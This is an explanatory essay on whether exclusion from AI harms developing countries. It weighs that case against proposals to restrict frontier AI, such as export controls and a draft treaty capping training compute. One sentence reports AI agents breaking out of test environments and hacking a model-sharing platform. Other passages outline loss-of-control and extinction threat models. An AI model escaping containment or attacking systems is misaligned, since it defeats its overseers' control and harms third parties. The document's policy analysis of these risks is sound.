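# Being left behind as an AI risk, and what restrictive AI regimes cost developing countries

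## What it means to be left behind by AI, and which rules could cause it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can supply expertise that poor countries lack, but the same system can often help people do serious harm. A model that explains a chest scan to a nurse in a district with no radiologist may also be able to help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid. If a government forbids a company to build or export that model, the rule keeps it from the nurse as well as from the person who would misuse it.

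Governments and researchers disagree about which of those effects international AI rules should put first. Many developing countries, and a UN advisory body that reported in 2024, hold that missing AI's benefits is itself a grave risk. Others hold that the rules should first prevent catastrophe, even if they slow or narrow access to AI. Both concerns came up when the United Nations (2026) announced the first report of its new scientific panel on AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, warned that scientists cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, warned that AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind".

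### The terms

A *restrictive regime* is any set of international or national rules that limits who may train, buy, export or use advanced AI or the chips it runs on. People who propose such rules usually have in mind *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models improve quickly. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A rule that denies a country frontier models therefore withholds different models each year, and last year's may be good enough for many jobs in a clinic.

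*Compute* is the processing power, from chips and data centres, needed to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that only a handful of companies can afford it. By the panel's figures, the largest cloud and technology companies were on course to spend about $770 billion on capital investment in 2026. Using or adapting a finished model costs far less, so the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises most developing countries not to try to build frontier models in the near future.

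How a country gets access to a finished model also matters. Users of a proprietary model send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the model itself. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that others can download, run and adapt it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep patient data in the building, and no foreign company can switch the service off. This lack of outside control also worries people who fear misuse. The United Nations panel rated an open-weight developer's ability to limit misuse at "almost none", because anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and the developer cannot see them do it. The panel rated a proprietary developer's ability to limit misuse as the highest available, though still insufficient, and outsiders' control over a proprietary model as none.

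*Catastrophic risk* here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or extinction. It does not cover fraud, bias or job losses, though these are also serious.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best thing given up when someone makes a choice. In this dispute it means the gains from AI that a restriction delays or prevents, measured against what would have happened without the restriction. This is different from the *AI divide*, the gap between countries in access to AI, in use of it, and in the capacity to build, adapt and govern it. If every country had to wait five years for a better diagnostic model, the divide might not widen, but patients everywhere would go without the model's benefits for those five years.

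### Three ways of being left behind

The simplest way to be left behind by AI is to have no access to it. According to the World Bank, 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 54% in lower-middle-income countries and 93% in high-income ones. People without a connection cannot use a chatbot, even if export rules allow it. People with a connection can also lack access if a company does not offer its service in their country or charges more than they can pay. CRN Asia's *Microsoft's AI report highlights uneven adoption across countries* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a free chatbot and openly licensed models, found users in places where Western services are limited or expensive.

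A country can also have access to AI and gain little from it. The United Nations panel described a chain from the technology to access, then to adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. Access means a firm or ministry could use a model. Adoption means the model has become part of its regular work, which takes trained staff, usable data and often a reorganisation. Diffusion is the spread of that practice through the economy, and productivity and employment do not change much until it happens. The panel compared this with electricity, which reached factories decades before clear productivity gains because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

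To be useful, AI needs electricity, internet access, skills, local data and working institutions, which the World Bank calls its *complements*. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and the panel credited the results partly to an existing care network that followed up with patients. In Nigeria, the World Bank reports, a tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned medical norms better suited to those countries. The Nigerian clinicians had access to AI, but the tool did not fit their patients or budgets.

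The last way to be left behind is to use AI, perhaps heavily, without having any influence over it. The United Nations panel warned that countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over the standards and safeguards of the AI they use, and over how well it fits local needs. For example, current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and a safeguard built around American usage may miss a mobile money scam in an East African language. A government that wants this fixed must either persuade a foreign company to fix it or have the engineers and compute to do the work at home.

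Most governments in developing countries also have little say in the rules. The panel cited a count by the UN's trade and development agency of 118 countries, most of them developing, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries that had, by the World Bank's count.

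Richer countries face this kind of dependence too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, warned that many traditional US allies risk being left behind in compute. Europeans are among the heaviest users of AI, yet all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one complex that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

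### How wide the gaps are

Compute is the most unevenly distributed of the inputs. According to the United Nations panel, in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15%, and all other countries together held 10%. The research institute Epoch AI used customs records and production data to track chips instead of clusters. On its page *Geopolitics of AI*, it estimated in October 2026 that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries. The two estimates count different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that compute is spreading.

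Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. According to World Bank figures for June 2025, high-income countries host 77% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, where many customers rent space in one building. Upper-middle-income countries host 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%.

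These numbers show where the clusters are, but a start-up in Nairobi can rent time on one in Virginia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that its location data do not establish who uses the clusters, because many serve customers through the cloud. Location and ownership do, however, largely determine who can refuse access.

Notable models tend to be made where the compute is. The United Nations panel counted 59 from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China, and 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies made 91% of the total, so a few boards of directors make many of the decisions about who may use a model and when.

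AI use is spread much more widely across countries than AI production, but there is very little of it in the poorest countries. By April 2025, about 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap is wider across whole populations because so few people in low-income countries are online. Multiplying these shares by the rates of internet use gives roughly one ChatGPT user per 500 people in low-income countries and more than one in five in high-income countries. The figures exclude people who use only DeepSeek or another rival.

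"Developing countries" is a loose label here because AI use differs widely among them. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), middle-income countries accounted for over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam among the top users, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. The poorer countries started from a low base, but one study of ChatGPT's users up to July 2025, which the World Bank summarised on its Development Impact blog, found relatively faster growth in low- and middle-income countries.

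Microsoft publishes the most regular newer figures. It estimates the share of working-age people who used any generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content) in a given period. The 2025 figures come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and the early 2026 figures from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the latest figures, which put the world average at 18.8%, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

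| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, and in percentage points it is, but the ratio has hardly changed. A working-age person in the North was about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as one in the South in early 2025, and about 1.78 times as likely a year later. The percentage-point gap is more useful for judging how many people are going without AI, and the ratio for judging whether the South's position relative to the North has worsened.

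These numbers have limitations. Microsoft adjusts data from its own products for differences in devices and operating systems, so the estimates probably depend more on adjustment where few people own a Windows computer. An average for the whole South also hides the fact that the poorest countries barely use AI. And how much a country uses AI is a poor guide to how much power it has over the technology. The United States, with most of the world's AI compute, ranked only 21st in use in early 2026, at 31.3%, while the United Arab Emirates came first at 70.1%, according to Microsoft.

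### The kinds of restriction

Four kinds of restriction come up in the dispute. Three of them exist in some form, and one is only a proposal.

China is the main target of chip export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, and it and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tight controls, argues that the limits on machines are why Chinese firms cannot produce AI chips at scale. Controls like these work because a few companies dominate the supply chain. ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia makes the chips and Nvidia in the United States designs them. Each has 80% or more of the world market for its step, so a few governments can block a sale almost anywhere. Smugglers still evade the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought China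 the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute.

Companies also withhold models or release them in stages, starting with chosen customers, and they mostly do so voluntarily. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds they set themselves, and the United Nations panel pointed out that no outsider verifies those thresholds. The panel also expected national security concerns to limit access to the most powerful models, which would move some of these decisions from companies to governments.

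Countries also have their own AI laws, which differ. The panel described some of them as contradicting one another and imposing their own compliance costs. Few of these laws bar a foreign company outright. The worry is that a company will decide the market is too small to justify the cost of complying, and will stay away or launch late. This deterrent effect needs to be shown with evidence from each country.

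Treaties to cap or halt frontier training remain proposals, some of them in draft. A cap would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model, and a halt would stop the largest training runs until governments agreed that it was safe to resume. Export controls let some countries keep building models while others cannot, whereas a treaty that bound every country would hold back the leaders most. If the treaty left existing models available, poorer countries might even narrow the gap in using them, but they would still miss out on whatever the models that were never trained could have done for them.

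## The case that exclusion from AI is itself a grave risk

Lists of AI risks usually start with harms caused by a system's actions, such as giving a patient bad advice, helping a hacker or escaping its operators' control. They leave out harms from lacking AI, such as deaths at a clinic from conditions an AI tool would have caught. People who call exclusion a risk want those harms included.

### The UN advisory body's "missed uses"

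*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives this idea a name. The United Nations formed the body in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. The body consulted more than 2,000 people in all regions, and its members adopted the report by majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every line.

The body defined *missed uses* as a failure to take up or share AI's benefits because people don't trust the technology or because something it needs is missing. It then turned to AI's "other risks", so it was counting missed uses as a risk, but it said only that they "could limit the opportunity envelope".

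They also included the idea in a box that sorts AI risks by who or what is vulnerable: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Under the economy, the box lists "Underuse of AI" just above "Overuse of AI", which the body also called "technosolutionism", the habit of turning to technology for every problem. The body set no threshold for either, but the pairing implies that there is a right amount of AI for a given job and that a country can use too little or too much. In a footnote, the members asked domain experts to assess claims of AI's benefits rigorously and to consider the alternatives. By that standard, showing that a country underuses an AI tool requires evidence that the tool works there and does more good than other things the money could buy.

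The body listed underuse as a risk because of the order in which it asked its questions. Its members thought that a complete list of AI's risks for all time was "a fool's errand", and proposed asking who is at risk, where, and who should answer for it before asking what the hazard is. An official who starts from the hazard "AI misdiagnoses patients" will look at hospitals that use AI, while one who starts from rural patients may find that the greatest threat to them is getting no diagnosis at all. The official would still have to find out how many patients go undiagnosed and whether AI would help them before concluding that exclusion is a grave risk.

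In May 2024, the body also polled 348 AI experts in 68 countries on how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Of these experts, 74% were concerned or very concerned about inequalities arising from control and ownership of AI, just below the shares for damage to information (78%) and the use of AI in war by states (75%). Fewer than half were this concerned about unintended harms from autonomous actions, including loss of human control (42%), or from AI systems interacting badly with one another (38%). The body separately asked the experts to name groups they feared AI might harm. Of the 188 who gave a usable answer, 46 named the global South and 43 marginalised communities.

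Those numbers support the worry about exclusion less than they seem to. The inequality item's example was wealth and power concentrating among individuals, corporations and other institutions, with no mention of countries. None of the 14 items concerned missing AI's benefits, even though the body built the list from the box that contains "Underuse of AI". And because the open question was about harm *by* AI, an expert could have written "global South" while thinking of deepfakes or lost jobs. So the experts worried about unequal power over AI, and about a quarter of those who answered the open question thought poorer countries were especially exposed, but nobody asked them how bad it would be to go without AI.

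The low figure for loss of control is also weak evidence that the danger is small. The question covered only the period to November 2025, and the body invited experts mainly from its own networks and those of the UN's technology envoy. Some may have changed their minds since. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that, in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

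The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI said countries miss AI's benefits mostly because they lack talent, compute, data and basic infrastructure. It also pointed to funding, citing an analysis of grants made by mostly American foundations from 2018 to 2023 for AI projects on the UN's development goals. Only 10% of those grants went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries.

The body's definition of missed uses lists "ineffective governance" as a cause, but not safety rules. The body treated good governance as something AI needs to be useful, much as it needs electricity, because people don't use tools they don't trust. It did want less "regulatory friction across borders", but that is a complaint about differing rules rather than strict ones. A government that wants to cite the body against safety rules therefore has to show for itself that those rules cause missed uses. The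 body also did not rank exclusion against catastrophe, since its box of risks lists underuse along with AI's interaction with nuclear and biological systems in no order of importance.

### What developing countries said in 2026

Two years later developing countries made the argument more forcefully at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, a policy organisation that developing countries set up in Geneva, used almost the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

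Uruguay's delegation treated AI as a development issue and proposed to judge the dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. It endorsed safe and trustworthy AI with human oversight, but insisted that countries need "concrete support" to put such principles into practice. It asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary financing, a dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination inside the UN. None of these requests was to lift a safety restriction, although the delegation also asked for "policy space", meaning room for each country to choose its own approach.

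Two of the South Centre's seven requests come closer to conflicting with a restrictive regime. It wanted technology transfer to be mandatory, and it wanted governments to promote open-source AI so that countries can adapt models to their own languages and avoid lock-in to one supplier. A regime that limited open-weight models would conflict with both. The South Centre also described a kind of dependence in which a country's data trains a foreign product that the country then has to rely on, and it asked for developing countries to control how others mine their data.

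Both organisations wanted more than access to AI. According to the Group of 77, the next divide will be over the capacity to develop, adapt and govern it. Before the Geneva meeting, Morocco's ambassador to the UN, Omar Hilale, said the question was "who decides, who benefits, and who is left behind", iAfrica reported. Hilale warned that if the dialogue failed, "exclusive clubs" would go on writing the rules.

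On 23 September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, in New York. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio warned the Council of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also gave warnings.

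Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, then drew the clearest link between safety rules and exclusion. Dar accepted much of the safety case. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he said that humans must stay in control and limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. But he warned that if a few countries or companies set the pace of frontier development while restrictions hold everyone else back, existing divides will widen, and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. "The risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all," Dar said, so a handful of companies or capitals should not decide how to manage them.

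At the same session, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and receiving standards that they had no proper part in writing (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

At the General Assembly's annual debate that week, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments. The bluntest was Nigeria's, delivered by Vice President Kashim Shettima: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to its uses in health care, education and farming.

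Of the eleven, only Nigeria and Argentina objected to caution as such, and Argentina's President Javier Milei was concerned about governments' power over inventors, which has little to do with poor countries missing out. India asserted each nation's right to develop its own models, which could conflict with a cap on training. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Barbados and South Africa asked for a part in writing the rules. The selection is too small to measure opinion across the developing world, but it gives little sign of a bloc that opposes safety rules, and more of these governments objected to having no say in the rules than to the rules themselves.

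### The World Bank's version

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, makes this case most forcefully in the foreword to the *World Development Report 2026*. Gill calls AI a "lifeline" that developing countries should grasp before it slips away. For the first time, Gill argues, a text message or a voice call could bring scarce knowledge to millions of people in clinics, courts, schools and farms. Gill adds that even if AI falls well short of the hype, these people would be better off than they are now, and that "nothing else on the horizon offers as much upside".

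Gill warned in the foreword of lost call-centre jobs, shortages of electricity and water, dependence on foreign technology, misinformation and political repression. Gill saw these dangers as a reason to act sooner, because a country on the sidelines suffers many of them anyway and has fewer means to respond. But Gill advised poorer countries to let richer ones "agonize" about the possibility that AI dooms humanity, and to ask instead whether they will once again arrive late to a technological revolution.

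Gill didn't estimate the chance of catastrophe or argue that it is low. The advice can still be sound without either if its readers have no influence over the danger. A finance ministry in Malawi can't change what happens in a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can decide whether district clinics get a tool for reading X-rays, so time spent worrying about the laboratory is taken from the clinics. The reasoning fails when the ministry has some influence, for instance when its government has to vote on a treaty.

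Gill's evidence that lateness harms countries comes from history. By Gill's figures, Britain was about four times as rich per person as India at the start of the first Industrial Revolution and ten times as rich by the end of the 20th century. A difference in growth of only about 0.4 percentage points a year would produce that change over roughly 240 years (the natural logarithm of 10/4, divided by 240, is 0.0038). The part of the analogy that carries over best to AI is that a country that adopts useful technology a little more slowly than its rivals may not notice much in any one year and can still end up very far behind.

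Other parts carry over less well. Britain was already four times as rich as India when the revolution began, so missing the revolution can't explain that part of the gap. Gill also left out colonial rule, although Britain governed much of India for most of the period, until 1947. And India did get steam engines. Its first passenger railway opened in 1853, and steam-powered cotton mills were running in Bombay within a few years. Incomes still fell behind, which may have had more to do with who controlled trade, taxes and investment than with access to the technology. That would support Wagner's complaint about being a mere user more than Gill's advice to adopt quickly.

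The analogy with industrialisation also has no counterpart to the danger that the other side fears. Nobody in 1780 had reason to think that an engine in Lancashire might kill people in Bengal. The closest parallel came later with climate change, in which countries that industrialised late suffer from the emissions of those that industrialised early. Dunya News reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has compared the debates over AI and climate change and argued that developing nations should have an equal voice in both. A poor country can miss the benefits of a technology and still bear the risks that other countries create with it.

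### The argument, step by step

The speeches and reports differ in emphasis, but one can assemble a common argument from them:

1. AI can cheaply supply some of the expertise whose absence now costs people in poor countries their lives and livelihoods.
2. Countries without enough money, skills, infrastructure and influence will miss much of that benefit.
3. As a result, people in those countries will die or stay poor who otherwise would not, and their countries will fall further behind and lose influence.
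4. An avoidable harm of this kind counts as a risk, even if it comes from the lack of a technology.
5. So exclusion from AI is a grave risk, and international AI rules should aim to prevent it.

The UN advisory body, the Group of 77 and the South Centre need only these five steps to make their case. An opponent of a restrictive regime also has to claim that rules meant to prevent catastrophe would cause considerable exclusion. Dar made that claim only about rules that a few powers set for everyone else. Without that claim, a person can accept all five steps and still favour a strict treaty. A group of governments could, for example, halt the largest training runs and pay to put existing tools into clinics.

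The argument depends on two empirical questions: whether AI can supply the expertise, and whether rules are what keeps people from getting it. It also depends on whether a missed benefit counts as a risk at all, which is partly a philosophical question.

### Is a missed benefit a risk?

A sceptic can object that "risk" is the wrong word for exclusion from AI, because people who miss out on a benefit haven't lost anything. A village that had no radiologist last year and has none this year is no worse off than before, even if AI might have made the villagers better off.

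That depends on the comparison. The villagers are no worse off than they were last year, but a patient may have died of tuberculosis that a working tool at the clinic would have caught. Many philosophers define harm by the second kind of comparison, so that an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Doctors often think the same way when they speak of the risk of not vaccinating a child, even though the direct cause of death would be measles.

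If every missed use of AI counted as a risk, almost everything would be a risk, including a shopkeeper writing advertisements by hand. Missing a benefit should count as a grave risk only if the benefit was realistically possible and would have prevented something bad in itself, such as death, blindness or hunger. If a clinic has no electricity and no staff to treat the patients it diagnoses, a ban on the diagnostic model does not yet harm those patients.

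These limits exclude part of what the UN advisory body means by "missed uses", which covers any benefit that people fail to take up. They do not exclude the central cases, such as a death that a proven and affordable tool would have prevented. It is hard to see why such a death should matter less because no machine caused it.

It may still matter who is responsible. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they usually count stopping a rescuer as doing harm. If a district has no AI because nobody paid for a power line, richer countries have at most allowed harm. If nurses there were using a model and a new rule takes it away, the governments behind the rule have come much closer to doing harm. Most of the exclusion the UN advisory body described is like the missing power line, while Dar was worried about governments that block access to AI.

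A treaty that stops companies from training a better model falls somewhere between taking a tool away from people and failing to provide one. It removes no existing tool, but it does interfere with people who were going to build one. People who judge policies only by their outcomes will ignore this distinction and count the deaths that result. But anyone who accepts the distinction can consistently hold that exclusion is a very serious problem and that safety rules are little to blame for it.

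### What a country stands to lose

"Falling behind" can mean three losses, and a restriction affects each differently. A country loses in absolute terms when its people are worse off than they would have been with AI, whatever happens elsewhere. It loses in relative terms when other countries pull ahead. It loses bargaining power when others gain more control over the technology it depends on.

| Loss | Example | If every country has to wait for better AI | If only some countries have to wait |
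|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A patient dies whom a better tool would have saved | Grows everywhere | Grows in the countries that wait |
| Relative | An exporter loses orders to a foreign rival with better AI | Stays the same or shrinks | Grows |
| Bargaining power | A ministry can't get a foreign company to fix a faulty safeguard | Depends on who writes and runs the rules | Grows |

The absolute loss matters most morally. If a tool would avert 2,000 deaths a year in a country and arrives three years late, 6,000 people die whom it would have saved. Whether a neighbouring country had the tool on time makes no difference to them. But this calculation applies only to tools that work in local conditions, and only to the delay that the restriction itself causes. If clinics would have needed two of those three years to get a reliable connection anyway, the restriction accounts for 2,000 of the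 deaths.

Gill's comparison of Britain and India is about relative loss, which on its own is a poor argument against restrictions that bind everyone. A worldwide halt to frontier training might narrow the gap between rich and poor countries without making anyone in Lagos healthier. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, because reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off does not obviously help anyone. People who object to a worldwide halt on behalf of poor countries therefore need to argue from absolute losses.

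Relative loss does matter when trade turns it into absolute loss. The UN advisory body's list of AI's economic risks includes the end of the traditional route out of poverty, which is to export goods and services made with cheap labour. Gill had the same worry about call centres and entry-level office work. But a worker in Manila may lose a job because a bank in London has replaced an outsourcing contract with AI, however much AI the Philippines uses. Wider access to AI might help the country find other work for its people, but it won't bring the contract back. Slower progress in frontier AI might have kept the contract there for longer.

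Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports a July 2026 speech in Shanghai in which Guterres said AI could bring "greater divides in income, in opportunity, in security" unless governments deal with the concentration of compute, expertise and investment. In September he named deepening inequalities, runaway AI and the climate crisis as "three existential threats". This comes closer than anything in the advisory body's account to treating inequality as a threat equal to losing control of AI. But he named inequality in general, and exclusion from AI is only one possible cause of it.

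Loss of bargaining power is the hardest of the three to dismiss as a mere missed gain, because it gives someone else power over the country. A foreign supplier can raise its prices, change its terms or leave. The country may also be absent when others write the rules. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 118 countries with no part in the main AI initiatives outside the UN. They included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group made up of Western Europe and its allies.

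Some governments think they have something to bargain with. Jahangir and Hendrix report that South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, tied a role in setting the rules to Africa's critical minerals, and that the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, pointed to cobalt. Without threatening to withhold supplies, both reminded the countries that build data centres where some of the materials come from.

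The two camps are also closest on bargaining power. Bengio named concentration of power as one of the three main threats he described to the Security Council, along with misuse and loss of control. A strict regime could meet much of the complaint if all countries had a real part in running it, which is roughly the condition Dar set. They would need more than a vote. The South Centre asked for developing countries to have institutions that can test, evaluate and verify AI systems, since a government that can't check a safety claim has to rely on others to do it.

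Gill's advice fits badly with this demand. If developing countries leave worrying about catastrophe to rich countries, they also let rich countries decide how much danger justifies a restriction, which models it covers and when it ends. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that the rules for AI must be ones "every State has had the opportunity to shape". Some of those rules will be about catastrophic risk, and a government needs its own view of how large that risk is to help shape them.

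## The case for putting the prevention of catastrophe first

Most people who would put catastrophe first accept that AI could save lives in poor countries and that some of those people would die if it were slowed down. They think slowing it down is still worth it, and that poor countries have as much reason to accept this as anyone else. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including Bengio, signed a statement calling for a ban on *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and until the public strongly supported building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, turned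 that demand into a draft treaty.

Their fear comes from how developers make AI. An automated training process sets a model's hundreds of billions of parameters or more, instead of engineers writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read those numbers and tell what goals the model has. Researchers call the problem of giving AI the goals people intend *alignment*. Scher and colleagues think companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone solves this problem, which they think could lead to human extinction.

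### Delay and irreversibility

If a better diagnostic model arrives ten years late, patients go without it for those ten years, but later patients still benefit. No one would be left to benefit if AI killed everyone. The same reasoning applies if people survive but permanently lose control of AI, since they could not go back and choose a slower path.

The argument is weaker for catastrophes that humanity would survive. Scher and colleagues list war, engineered pathogens and police-state surveillance among the dangers of advanced AI, but think humanity could probably survive them. They consider AI that can permanently disempower people a greater and more irreversible danger. Someone who fears only misuse therefore has to compare two large but limited losses, and can't rely on irreversibility to choose between them.

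The argument also assumes that humanity will survive to collect the delayed gains. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to human survival, including those from synthetic biology. Delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but it also means humanity faces the other threats for longer without that help. On this reasoning, delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is low.

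A more personal objection is that people who die during the delay never recover their loss. A woman who dies of a cancer that a new model would have caught in 2031 gains nothing if the model arrives in 2041. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risk of death affects people's impatience, helps to explain why defenders of delay still treat extinction differently from individual deaths. Individuals die at different times, so others survive to raise children and carry on what the dead cared about, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do this. The difference matters only to people who care about someone besides themselves, so a selfish person with a year to live might sensibly want faster AI at almost any risk to everyone else.

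A pause would do more than postpone AI's benefits, because some people whom AI could have saved would die in the meantime. Defenders of delay can still argue that the loss is limited, and that it shrinks if useful AI remains available during the pause.

### Why every country is exposed

An engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control could kill everyone in a village that has no electricity and so gets nothing from a diagnostic model. Countries acting alone will tend to do too little about such risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2007 paper by Matheny that describes extinction risks as market failures, because a person who pays to reduce them gets no perceptible benefit. Similarly, a government that slows its own AI industry bears the whole cost, while about eight billion people share the extra safety. A common rule helps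 because each country gives something up on condition that the others do too. Since every country is exposed, the same reasoning supports Dar's view that a handful of governments should not write the rule alone.

### Why supporters resist exemptions

Exempting low-income countries from a treaty could undermine it, even though none of them trains frontier models now. A foreign company could build its next data centre in an exempt country, much as shipowners register their vessels where the rules are lightest. If that company built a superintelligence and lost control of it, everyone else's restraint would not have prevented the catastrophe.

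Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, it would probably take a couple of years for the next developer to catch up. They also cite a historical trend of better algorithms cutting the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, the computation needed falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so a country that poses no danger today may pose one before long.

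This is a good argument against exempting anyone from limits on training, but not for keeping a clinic from using an existing model, unless that use is itself dangerous. It also creates a problem for supporters of a treaty. If one defector can defeat the treaty, then patchy enforcement would leave most of its burdens in place and provide little of the safety.

### What the draft treaty would ban and allow

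The draft limits the computation used in training because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It measures this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a finished model, including one older than the treaty, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
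| Other training with more than 10²² FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared facility, under monitoring |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large clusters |

Developers had already passed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues set it this low to leave room for improvements in algorithms, and they chose the 16-chip limit to match it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, which makes it impractical to train a banned model on an undeclared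 cluster.

Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and chip production would stop wherever they could not. The treaty would restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, since either could make the caps useless. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

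The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. A technical body could let developers of medical technology exceed the training cap, although either the United States or China could veto the exception. People could keep using the chatbots and other general models they already have.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". They also expect it to create some risk of authoritarian abuse, give up America's lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They don't estimate how large the lost benefits would be or which countries would lose most, which is a serious gap because they want nearly every country to join.

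The promise to leave existing models alone also rests on a judgement from August 2025 that running them would not greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. That is less safe to assume now. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that AI agents outperform human researchers on research-engineering tasks of up to two hours, and that AI reportedly writes 75% of developers' new code. Scher and colleagues themselves say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. A halt that began today might therefore leave less AI freely available than the draft promises, and a later halt might leave even less.

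### Sharing the benefits that remain

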